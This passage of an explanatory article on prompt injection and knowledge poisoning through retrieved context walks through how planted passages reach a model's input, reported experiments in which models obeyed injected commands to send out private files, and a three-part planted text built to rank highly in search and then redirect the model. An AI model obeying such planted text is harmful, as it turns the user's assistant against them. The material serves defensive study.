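# Retrieved and Assembled Context as a Source of Injected Content in Language-Model Systems

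## How does outside text get into a language model's input?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by continuing the text it receives. It can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in its input, so most products built on such models add other people's writing to that input. A chat assistant searches the web, an office assistant reads mail and shared files, and a programming agent opens a project's files. This makes answers more current and easier to check, but it also lets anyone who can write to those sources put text into the model's input. A hidden instruction or false statement that an outsider deliberately plants this way is called injected content.

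### One sequence of tokens

Models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the whole text a model receives for one response, measured in tokens.

Ordinary software, called the harness, assembles the model's input. It collects the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever else the task needs, and joins them into a single sequence. Each part has a label called its role. Four roles are common: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the results of programs that the model has called. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format documents the exact layout for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In that format, the developer's instructions have a separate role, between system and user. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins,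 which role it has and where its content starts and ends.

A tool call shows how the sequence grows. The harness first lists the available tools in the developer's message, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. If the user asks about the weather, the model writes a message addressed to the weather function, with a city as the argument, and ends it with a token that makes the harness stop generation. The harness runs the function and writes the result into a new message labeled with the tool's name. It then passes the instructions, the question, the reasoning so far, the call and the result back to the model. The temperature and the user's question both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, distinguished only by their labels.

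### Retrieval-augmented generation

The best-known way to add outside text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from an outside collection and places them in the context window to help the model answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* because trained models store their knowledge in their parameters, which makes it hard to revise that knowledge or see where an answer came from. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and a second network did the same for each question. The system then gave the passages whose embeddings best matched the question's to BART, a text generator with 400 million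 parameters.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that answered from its parameters alone. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the collection, without retraining. This means that anyone who can change the collection can also change the system's answers.

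Their generator read each passage separately. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for a passage and $y$ for the answer, one version of the system computed

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top }K} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),$$

an average over the $K$ best passages in which each counts according to its retrieval score $p(z\mid x)$. Later systems have mostly dropped the averaging. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a guide for developers from 2024, gives the simpler recipe that became common: split the documents into passages (many engineers call them chunks) of at most a few hundred tokens, embed them, store the embeddings in a database, find the passages closest to the query and add them to the prompt. All $K$ passages then stand in one text, beside each other and beside the question, and a sentence in one of them can comment on the rest.

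"Closest" needs a measure, and a common one is cosine similarity. For a query embedding $q$ and a passage embedding $d$ it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Real embeddings have a thousand or more numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the query be (1, 2, 0). A passage at (2, 4, 1) scores 10/(√5·√21), or about 0.98, while one at (2, 0, 3) scores 2/(√5·√13), or about 0.25. Lewis and colleagues used the plain inner product, the numerator alone, which also rewards long arrows: doubling the first passage's numbers would double its inner product and leave its cosine unchanged. When all embeddings have length one, the two measures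 rank passages identically.

The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top $K$. Developers choose $K$, and their choices vary widely. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, split 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and tried values of $K$ from 4 to 200. The formula does not take into account who wrote a passage, so an outsider's passage can be among the $K$.

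### Sources beyond a prepared collection

The first RAG system drew on a single encyclopaedia as it stood on one date, which was easy to vouch for, but the sources soon multiplied. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the routes that were open three years after that first system. Bing Chat read search results and, through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, the page the user had open. Mail programs had begun to pass incoming messages to a model, so a sender could put text into the model's input by emailing the user. A ChatGPT plugin searched personal files and documentation. Code-completion tools read code that a programmer had imported from public repositories. Users also pasted in text they had copied from other people's websites.

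Older systems run one search before the model starts to write, whereas an agent can keep searching as it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The agent keeps light references such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads the material behind them when it needs it, an approach that Anthropic calls "just in time". It can write a query, read the results, then write a narrower query and open a file that the results mentioned. What it reads at one step affects what it fetches next, so a page can lead it to other pages.

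Sometimes a system loads a whole collection of documents into the prompt without searching it. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to do this if their collection came to less than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Banerjee and colleagues test models on inputs of up to a million characters. Loading everything removes the risk that a search will miss the right passage, but it also means that every sentence in the collection reaches the model, including unwanted ones.

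Project instruction files, agents' saved notes and tool descriptions also enter the input, so routinely that a user may not think of them as sources. Coding agents read these instruction files. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, places any file named CLAUDE.md in the context window at the start, so anyone who can edit that file in a shared project can add text to the agent's context before the user's task begins. Agents also save notes outside the context window and load them again later, and whatever text went into the notes returns each time they are loaded. OpenAI's format puts tool descriptions in the developer's message, so a description written by an outside company is labeled as the developer's text.

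The retrieved material can also be images. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of web pages, searches about 30 million image tiles of Wikipedia, and passes the best matches to a model that reads images.

### Context engineering

Context engineering is the work of choosing, shortening, ordering and formatting everything that goes into a model's limited context window. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the candidates for that space. It distinguishes context engineering from prompt engineering, which concerns the wording of instructions. A developer writes a prompt once and revises it, but the context has to be chosen again every time the harness calls the model, because a working agent keeps producing new material.

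Keeping the input small matters because models use long inputs less well than short ones. Anthropic describes "context rot," in which a model recalls details from its input less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Part of the explanation is the models' transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs. Training data also contain more short sequences than long ones. Anthropic advises looking for the smallest set of informative tokens that makes the desired result likely.

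Long tasks often require rewriting the context. In compaction, a model summarises a conversation that is about to fill the window, and the harness starts a new window with the summary. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs in that summary and adds the five files the agent opened most recently. A milder method is to delete only old tool results. Large jobs may go to sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own windows. Each can read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

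All of this helps improve accuracy and reduce cost, but it also makes statements harder to trace to their source. A claim from a web page can survive in a summary written entirely by the model. Once the harness deletes the tool result that contained the claim, the conversation may keep the conclusion but have no record of the page it came from.

### What preparation leaves out

Summarization happens late in the process of bringing a document into the context window. Several steps come before it, and most of them can remove some of the document's provenance, which is the record of who wrote it, where the system obtained it and how it changed along the way.

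**Parsing** turns a web page, a PDF or a slide into plain text. Wang and colleagues call even the best converters for web pages brittle and lossy, since they drop emphasis and layout and flatten or lose tables. In their text-based comparison system, which used Wikipedia to answer the short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, accuracy was 60.7% with one converter and 71.6% with another. Losing the layout also makes the origin of text harder to see, because visitors use layout to tell an article from an advertisement or a reader's comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers replaced existing comments on web pages with planted text and then ran a common extraction tool. The tool removes menus and similar page elements, but 71.9% of the planted comments came through. The paper is about web text that companies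 collect to train models, but RAG systems use the same kind of tool, and its output combines a stranger's comment and the publisher's article into one text.

Styling can also hide words from a human reader, for example by setting the font size to zero or telling the browser not to display them. A converter that discards the styling but keeps the words turns this hidden text into ordinary text. Whether this happens depends on the software. For its tests, *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) loaded each page in a browser and extracted both the full source and the text a visitor would see; only the full source includes the hidden words. *Co-Scraper* (2026) describes a tool that deletes invisible elements before any other processing. In the test pipeline of *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), this cleaning is optional. The same pipeline also extracts the text layer of PDF files and the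 titles and descriptions inside SVG images, which may differ from what appears on the screen.

The next step is **splitting** documents into passages. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that a single embedding of a document with many themes blurs its details, which is one reason to split documents even when the context window is long. Longer inputs also cost more and take more time. But splitting separates a passage from the text around it. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence from a financial filing which reports that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. On its own, the sentence doesn't identify the company or the quarter. According to Banerjee and colleagues, passages typically also lose their author, date and place in the hierarchy of sections. To expose the problem, they wrote test questions that identify scientific papers as a colleague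 might, by the first author's surname or a few words of the title. A search engine has little to match to such a question when a paragraph lacks its author's name.

Splitting can also mix sources up. In the company knowledge base described in *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026), splitting at fixed thresholds produced 272 passages that combined text from different sections. Passages under identical headings in different documents received similar embeddings, so a question about one document retrieved passages from another.

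To remedy this, developers can split documents along headings and paragraphs, store details such as company and year in a separate record with each passage, or begin each passage with the titles of its document and sections. In 2024, Anthropic had a model read the whole document and write 50 to 100 tokens of explanation for each passage. In its tests, the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, and to 2.9% when a keyword search also used the explanations.

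These additions help the system find the right passage and restore some of what the reader needs, but they are weaker evidence of origin than they appear to be. The titles and the model's explanation both come from the document, so an outsider who writes the document also supplies the material for them. Neither addition records who had permission to edit the file.

**Ranking and reranking** determine which passages the system keeps. Many systems combine embeddings with BM25, a keyword method that is better at matching exact strings such as error codes, and merge the two lists. A second model, the reranker, may then read the query with each candidate and score the candidates again. Anthropic passed 150 candidates to a reranker and kept 20, which brought the failure rate down to 1.9%. These scores measure relevance, so a system can have excellent records of who wrote each passage and not use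 them at this stage.

**Shortening, ordering and formatting** produce the final text. Besides summarizing passages, a harness may trim them to fit. It usually orders them by rank, so a paragraph from an official manual can come directly before one from an anonymous forum. Banerjee and colleagues compare two ways of formatting retrieved paragraphs. The flat version joins them in order of rank, while the structured version puts each one under its paper's title and abstract and marks the gaps between fragments. Only the structured version shows where one document ends and the next begins. Its labels are also text in the context window, and they are only as reliable as the information the harness used to make them.

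### A question about travel expenses

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how to submit a travel reimbursement. The assistant searches the company's documents with $K=3$. The top three passages score 0.82, 0.77 and 0.74 on cosine similarity to the question; a fourth, about parking permits, scores 0.51 and is left out. (The company and the figures are invented.) The harness appends the three passages to the question in the flat style. The table shows the result, and its right column lists facts that the company has on file but the model does not receive.

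| Part of the input | Text in the context window | Origin, absent from the input |
|---|---|---|
| System role | You answer staff questions about company policy. Use the passages supplied with the question. | The assistant's developer |
| User role, question | How do I submit a travel reimbursement? | The employee |
| User role, passage 1 | File the claim in the expense portal within 30 days of your return and attach a receipt for each item. | Finance handbook; only the finance department can edit it |
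| User role, passage 2 | Your manager approves the claim first. The money arrives with the next salary payment. | Intranet page; only the personnel department can edit it |
| User role, passage 3 | For trips booked through an agency, attach the agency's invoice in place of the ticket receipt. | File in a shared folder; travel agencies and other suppliers can upload to it |

This input is harmless, and a good answer would use all three passages. The supplier folder exists because agencies need somewhere to leave invoices and instructions. But the third passage, which comes from that folder, has the same standing in the input as the finance department's rule. If a supplier, or someone who has stolen a supplier's password, uploads a different file on the same topic, text from that file can appear in place of the third passage.

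The company could have built the assistant as an agent. The model would then call a search tool with its own query, perhaps "travel expense procedure", and the tool would return the passages in a message with the tool role. The model might open the supplier's file to read the rest, or search again with a term it found there. The same words would reach the model under a different label, possibly with more of the outsider's text around them.

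### Injection, poisoning and rank

A planted passage can contain an instruction or a false statement. In the travel example, an uploaded file might contain an instruction for the assistant to send employees to another website. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads and needs no access to the user's message. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 to distinguish this attack from direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. An indirect attacker instead targets someone else's session from a distance, and that user may see nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected the model in the Edge sidebar even when the page's visitor could not see them.

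The uploaded file might instead give the model no commands and simply state, in the tone of a company manual, that claims go to a mail address that belongs to the attacker. This is knowledge poisoning in the narrow sense, meaning injected content that supplies falsehoods for the model to repeat or act on. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term more broadly to any malicious content that enters a collection before retrieval, including content that carries commands. Under that definition, knowledge poisoning accounts for 42 of the 64 attack papers in the survey. The narrow sense is more useful for judging defences, because a filter that looks for commands would miss a false address.

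Model developers handle conflicting commands with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles to decide whose instructions prevail. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the same idea for its models generally, under the name "chain of command", with an authority level for each instruction. In the travel question, the rank of the supplier's passage depends on the design. The simple design puts it in the user role, level with the employee's own words, while the agent design puts it in the tool role, the lowest. Ranking by role can protect the employee only if the harness gives the supplier's text the right label, and it doesn't help with the false mail address, which conflicts with no one's instructions.

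## Why can a model obey a passage it was only asked to read?

Even when the supplier's file in the travel example is labeled correctly, the instruction hierarchy protects the employee only if the model follows it. Models learn to follow the hierarchy from examples, and nothing in their basic computation requires them to.

### The same computation for instructions and passages

The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The table has one entry per token, so the word "send" gets the same numbers in the developer's instructions and in a supplier's file. These numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from the positions before it, an operation known as attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*,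 write this step for a position $c$, such as the one where the model is about to produce its next word, as

$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$, $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight from position $c$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ is a table of learned weights. The first sum runs over the developer's text $T$ and the second over text from outside, $U$. Both use the same $W_V$, and the model adds them, so the result mixes the two sources after one layer. A model that gave all outside text a weight of zero would avoid the mixing, but it couldn't use a passage to answer a question.

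A role marker, such as the reserved token that opens a tool message, has an embedding and influences later positions through attention, as other tokens do. The strength and direction of that influence depend on training. Roles began as a formatting habit. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that an early model given "What is 1+1?" might reply "What is 2+2?" because it was continuing the text. Users therefore typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to make an answer the likely continuation, and developers later replaced these words with markers that software inserts.

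Training also encourages models to obey. Developers reward a chat model for carrying out requests, and legitimate requests can appear almost anywhere in its input, including the system prompt and the user's messages. Developers also train models to treat tool results as information to use in carrying out the user's requests. The model therefore has to learn to follow instructions in general but not those in certain places, such as tool results.

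### One sentence in several tasks

The exception is hard to learn because the wording of a sentence doesn't settle whether the model should act on it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give an example with no attacker. They set up a simulated email assistant with Phi-3-medium, told it never to act on requests inside emails, and asked it for a summary. In one email, the sender announced a team-building event and asked the recipient to send back a message with the subject "Confirm", and the model called the function that sends mail.

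Daniel's request was legitimate, but he addressed it to a person. If the user had asked for something else, sending the message could have been correct:

| The user's request | What the assistant should do with Daniel's sentence |
|---|---|
| Summarise my new mail. | Report that Daniel wants a confirmation, and send nothing |
| Translate Daniel's mail into French. | Translate the sentence, and send nothing |
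| Do what Daniel asks in his mail. | Send the confirmation |

A list of forbidden phrases can't produce the results in this table, because Daniel's words are the same in every row. A filter strict enough to remove his sentence would break the third task and damage a lot of ordinary mail, while a looser one would leave the decision to the model. Attackers can also reword their text to avoid a filter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe filtering by words alone as fragile, because a change of script, formatting or language can preserve the meaning and defeat the filter.

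Some tasks don't fit into a single row of the table. A programmer who tells an agent to set up a project by following its instruction file gives that file authority, without having read it. The programmer presumably wants the agent to carry out the installation steps but ignore a line that asks for passwords. To tell the two apart, the agent has to judge what the programmer meant to delegate, which it can't determine from the file's label alone, even if the label is correct.

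### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues turned the problem into a quantity that researchers can measure. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra instruction $x$, called the probe. The separation score compares the model's behaviour with the probe in each of the two places:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

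where $\mathcal D$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many examples. A model that merely joins its two inputs gives the same output either way and scores zero. A model that carries out the probe only when it stands among the instructions scores high.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because it has too many possible outputs. The practical version uses a witness, a word that almost certainly appears if the model carries out the probe and almost never appears otherwise. In one example, the model must classify the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch. A probe after that sentence asks for the name of a group of crows, and the witness is "murder". Phi-3 classified the sentiment as negative and then answered the probe, while two Gemma models gave only the sentiment.

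The practical score covers only the examples in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those examples in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data instead. As an invented example, suppose the witness appears in 900 of 1,000 outputs when the probe is in the instructions, and in 630 of those 900 cases it also appears when the probe is in the data. The practical score is then 270/900, or 30%. The utility score is the share of all examples in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, here 90%. It helps avoid crediting a model for ignoring the probe when the model can follow few instructions of any kind.

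Zverev and colleagues built a set of 9,160 such examples from 30 types of task and found that none of the models they tested achieved high separation. Careful prompt wording and fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, either failed to improve separation much or made the models less useful. The test covers single exchanges with models from 2024 and earlier, and its probes are harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how a model treats a dangerous request. Researchers still use it to evaluate model designs such as *ASIDE* (2025), which gives instructions and data different embeddings.

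### How models infer who is speaking

A model may have a low separation score because it fails to register where a sentence came from, or because it registers that the sentence came from a tool and acts on it anyway. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal states.

Researchers placed identical passages of neutral web text under each of five role labels (system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool) and recorded the model's internal activations at each token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the role from those activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the label. For a new token, it outputs a probability for each role.

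The researchers then tried the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% when they removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. The style of the writing had the same effect as the label, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

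One experiment imitated an indirect injection by placing users' sentences from 200 real conversations under a tool label. Across four open-weight models, the classifier gave these sentences a 76–88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. Tokens also registered less strongly as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and inserting system labels later in the input did not restore the signal.

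A further experiment linked these readings to behaviour. The researchers hid the same command, to send out a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions claimed that the user had written the command. In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the commands that registered least as user text and 70% of the time with those that registered most. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for the role each version claimed.

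This is good evidence that models judge authorship partly by style and by what a text claims about itself. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Their classifier shows that style and label leave overlapping traces, but it doesn't rule out that another part of the model's state preserves the true label. They also tested a plain injected command on a group of models. It succeeded in 26% of trials on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% on each of the others. They attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns, which would leave models exposed to unfamiliar attacks. Measurements of internal states cover only four models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters.

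A model may also defer to a text because it appears to come from a reliable source, without mistaking it for the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the models' internal numbers that corresponds to attributing a claim to a source. On prompts with retrieved documents, removing this direction made models in four families 22.5 to 31.2 percentage points less likely to adopt a wrong answer. Removing the directions for "user" or "assistant" had smaller effects. These figures come from the settings with the strongest results, so they probably overstate the typical effect, but they suggest that role confusion doesn't explain all deference.

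### Position, role and label

In an ordinary prompt, a system instruction comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so it is hard to tell which of these three features the model responds to. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated them by keeping the instructions fixed and changing only their delivery. It used 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario contained up to five conflicting instructions, for example over how to capitalise the names in a data file. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a project's configuration, the user, a tool result or a saved note, and software checked which one the model had followed. The study covers 14 open-weight models, most with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which gives 26 settings and almost 1.9 million replies.

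| How often a line won, by model family | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's or project's line, placed first in the system message, against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Which of two conflicting lines a model follows can thus depend on whether they share a message. Inside one message, the first line has a strong advantage, which shrinks or reverses when the lines arrive separately. Putting the operator's line in the system role protected it on gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank the roles, but much less on the Qwen models. In tasks that required a tool call or a file, models followed the policy less often in all 26 settings when it was in the system role than when it was labelled text in a user message. Laddha and colleagues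 caution that the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so changing the policy's role also changed its distance from those descriptions.

Most of these instructions were single lines with no surrounding text. For 50 of the tool and file scenarios, the researchers added realistic text around them, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words and a page of notes. With this text added, the later of two competing lines from the user, a tool or a saved note won more than half the time in 25 of 26 settings. The added text also weakened the operator's line on both gpt-oss models, from 76% to 46% on the smaller and from 85% to 70% on the larger.

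An agent reads its search results after the user's request, so order would often favour a planted instruction. But order does not decide everything, since the user's line won 53% to 79% of the time when the researchers presented it and a tool's line in both orders. The study leaves out attackers and closed commercial models, and its percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions. Counting every usable reply, including those in which the model took no action, lowers the operator's rate on the larger gpt-oss model from 76% to 51%. At most 2.9% of replies in any setting mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

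### Text with no marked boundary

Role labels give the model something to learn from, but there may be no labels inside a single message, as when a harness joins passages in the flat format or a person pastes in a document and keeps typing. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested the pasted case with 300 editing tasks. In each task, the user asked the model to revise a text and added a casual remark directly below it, such as a comment about having slept badly. The researchers counted how often the model copied or paraphrased the remark into the revised text.

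It did so in all 20 models, at rates from 7.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.7% for OLMo-2-32B. A blank line before the remark produced no significant improvement in any of them. Markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20, and a further instruction to leave out everything outside the markers helped more:

| Model | Remark on the next line | Blank line added | Markers around the text | Markers and instruction |
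|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 41.3% | 47.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |

Remarks that suited the document were harder to separate. When the remark was a code comment after code, or the equivalent for another kind of text, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 19% to 56%. These remarks also differed in meaning from the casual ones, so their fit with the document may not explain the whole increase.

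With no attacker and no request in the remark, the experiment measures confusion about sources rather than obedience. The error is also the reverse of the one in an injection, since the model mistakes the user's words for part of the document. The experiment still shows that models infer unmarked boundaries partly from content, which an outsider can imitate. The markers worked under favourable conditions, because each contained a short code absent from the pasted text and no one was trying to forge it.

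### Can training inside the model guarantee separation?

Better markers and training reduce these errors, but in a June 2026 preprint, Pant and colleagues argue that no method working only inside a model of the usual design can guarantee to eliminate them. Under the security property they use, a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory may depend on what an outside text means, but not on how that meaning is encoded.

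Their argument starts with recognising provenance. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^\star=\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}\bigr).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of states, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each state. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, with three possible states A, B and C, trusted text might produce A 90% of the time and B 10%, while untrusted text produces B 10% of the time and C 90%. The distance is ½(0.9 + 0 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the error is ½(1 − 0.9) = 5%. This is because the observer is always right about A and C, but can only guess on B, which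 comes up 10% of the time, and is wrong on half of those guesses.

Pant and colleagues next argue that attention in any useful model gives outside text some weight, so that text enters the computation that produces the model's decisions. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of encoding one meaning are practically endless, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model.

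The error formula is standard statistics, but it yields a positive error only if the two distributions overlap. Single token embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and ordinary text share words. This matters little in practice, since a model doesn't judge a word's origin without its context. For states that reflect context, the preprint assumes overlap without proving it. It supports the assumption by comparing 300 instruction texts with 300 user texts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic measures how far apart two collections are, and collections can be close together without overlapping. If a harness marks roles with reserved tokens and prevents outside text from producing them, the sequence contains enough information to identify each message's role, though a particular model may not preserve that information.

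A positive error can also be very small. With a distance of 0.999998, the observer would be wrong on average once in a million guesses. An attacker who searches for the rare failures will succeed more often than that, but the theorem gives no estimate of how hard the search would be.

The last step of the proof, that a model will fail on a new encoding, doesn't follow from the fact that finite training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on it. A program tested on a thousand sums may add every pair of numbers correctly, although the tests don't prove it. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that examples alone cannot certify a model as safe against every encoding. Even certification would not show that a model ignores planted orders, because the property forbids behaviour from depending on encoding but allows it to depend on meaning. A model that obeyed a planted order in every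 possible wording would satisfy it.

In the preprint's own behavioural test, Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models. The injected text changed the length and tone of the replies, but both models refused every time. They cite published attacks on other models as cases where injection did overcome refusal. They also exclude several designs from the theorem, including those that process trusted and untrusted text separately and those that use external software to decide which tool calls to allow. Even if the theorem holds, an organisation can therefore still prevent a particular harmful action by enforcing a rule outside the model.

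### The comparison with computer memory

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a much older security flaw. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that runs past its allotted space, and the processor executes it as code. Containing the problem took about three decades and many partial measures. Programmers added checks on the length of data, compilers placed warning values in memory from 1998, and the chip maker AMD introduced a hardware bit in 2003 that marks regions of memory as non-executable. Attackers found ways around several of these measures, and newer programming languages prevent the underlying mistake. Zverev and colleagues make a similar comparison and add SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

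Prompt injection resembles code injection in that material supplied as data can act as a command because both share a channel. The resemblance is also a reason to expect layered protection to work better than any single fix. But language models have no exact definition of an instruction, whereas processors do, and an operating system can mark a region of memory as data without knowing what the data mean. If a user asks an agent to follow the repair steps in a manual, a rule against acting on anything in the manual would block the task. Without that rule, the agent must decide which of the manual's sentences the user wanted it to follow.

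## Will a planted passage be retrieved?

An injected instruction has no effect if the model never reads it. Ye and colleagues hid their command in web pages that they told the agent to summarise, so the model was certain to receive it. Many other tests do something similar, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual arrangements. In some tests, the user asks the assistant to act on the latest email, which is the attacker's. In others, the planted text is the only one in the corpus, or the attack works only if the user's question contains special trigger words. A real attacker usually needs a search to pick their passage from thousands or millions of others, in response to a question that somebody else will write.

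### Two factors

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

A planted passage succeeds only if the system puts it in the context window and it then has its intended effect. If a planted instruction works 90% of the time when the model reads it, but the search returns it for only 2% of the relevant questions, the attack succeeds on 1.8% of those questions. A test that inserts the text by hand skips the search, so it would give a success rate of 90%.

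Multiplying figures from separate studies is risky, however, because the two factors can depend on each other. Words that an attacker adds to improve a passage's rank may also change how the model treats it. Many good clean answers to a question make a planted passage less likely to be retrieved, and may also make the model less likely to rely on it if it is.

### The score to exceed

Suppose a system keeps the top five passages, and the best clean ones for some question score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75 on cosine similarity. A planted passage that scores 0.40 never reaches the model, however persuasive its wording. One that scores 0.76 takes fifth place and pushes out the clean passage at 0.75, so the model gains the attacker's text and loses a piece of legitimate evidence. (The scores are invented.)

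The planted passage therefore has to score higher than the $K$th clean passage, here 0.75. Chang and colleagues call this score the competition level. It depends on the question, the corpus, and how many passages the developer keeps. With $K=3$, the planted passage would need to score above 0.79, so one at 0.76 would not be retrieved. Keeping 20 passages would make retrieval easier for the attacker, but the planted text would share the context window with more passages.

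A passage that contains only an instruction is less likely to be retrieved than one that contains a false answer, because it usually looks less like the user's question. An order to send a file, for example, has less in common with a question about travel expenses than a false statement about travel expenses does. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues planted passages with false answers and no added text to help retrieval. The passages reached the top five results for 46% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set.

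### From unreadable passages to two-part texts

Zhong and colleagues studied the first factor by itself in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). They built passages to score highly in embedding search. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the result in *HIJACKRAG* (2024) as nonsensical but retrievable text. According to Chang and colleagues, such methods need access to the embedding model's internal parameters. Outsiders don't have that access when the model is a commercial service.

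Getting a planted passage retrieved is not enough to steer the answer. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested existing methods for raising a document's rank against complete RAG systems, varying ten settings such as passage length, search method and model. Their attacker could guess roughly what a user would ask but didn't know how the system was configured. Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting answers that gave both the false and the correct information. A higher rank did not reliably make an attack succeed, and planting two or more unoptimised documents worked about as well as planting optimised ones. Changing the settings gave little protection, and the most protective combination badly damaged the system's normal answers. Attacks did succeed less often when several clean documents contained the same correct information.

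Zhang and colleagues designed a single text to both rank highly in the search and instruct the model. The first part resembles the expected question so that the search finds the text, the second draws the model away from that question, and the third states what the model should do. In the simplest version, the first part just repeats the question.

### One planted text in eleven corpora

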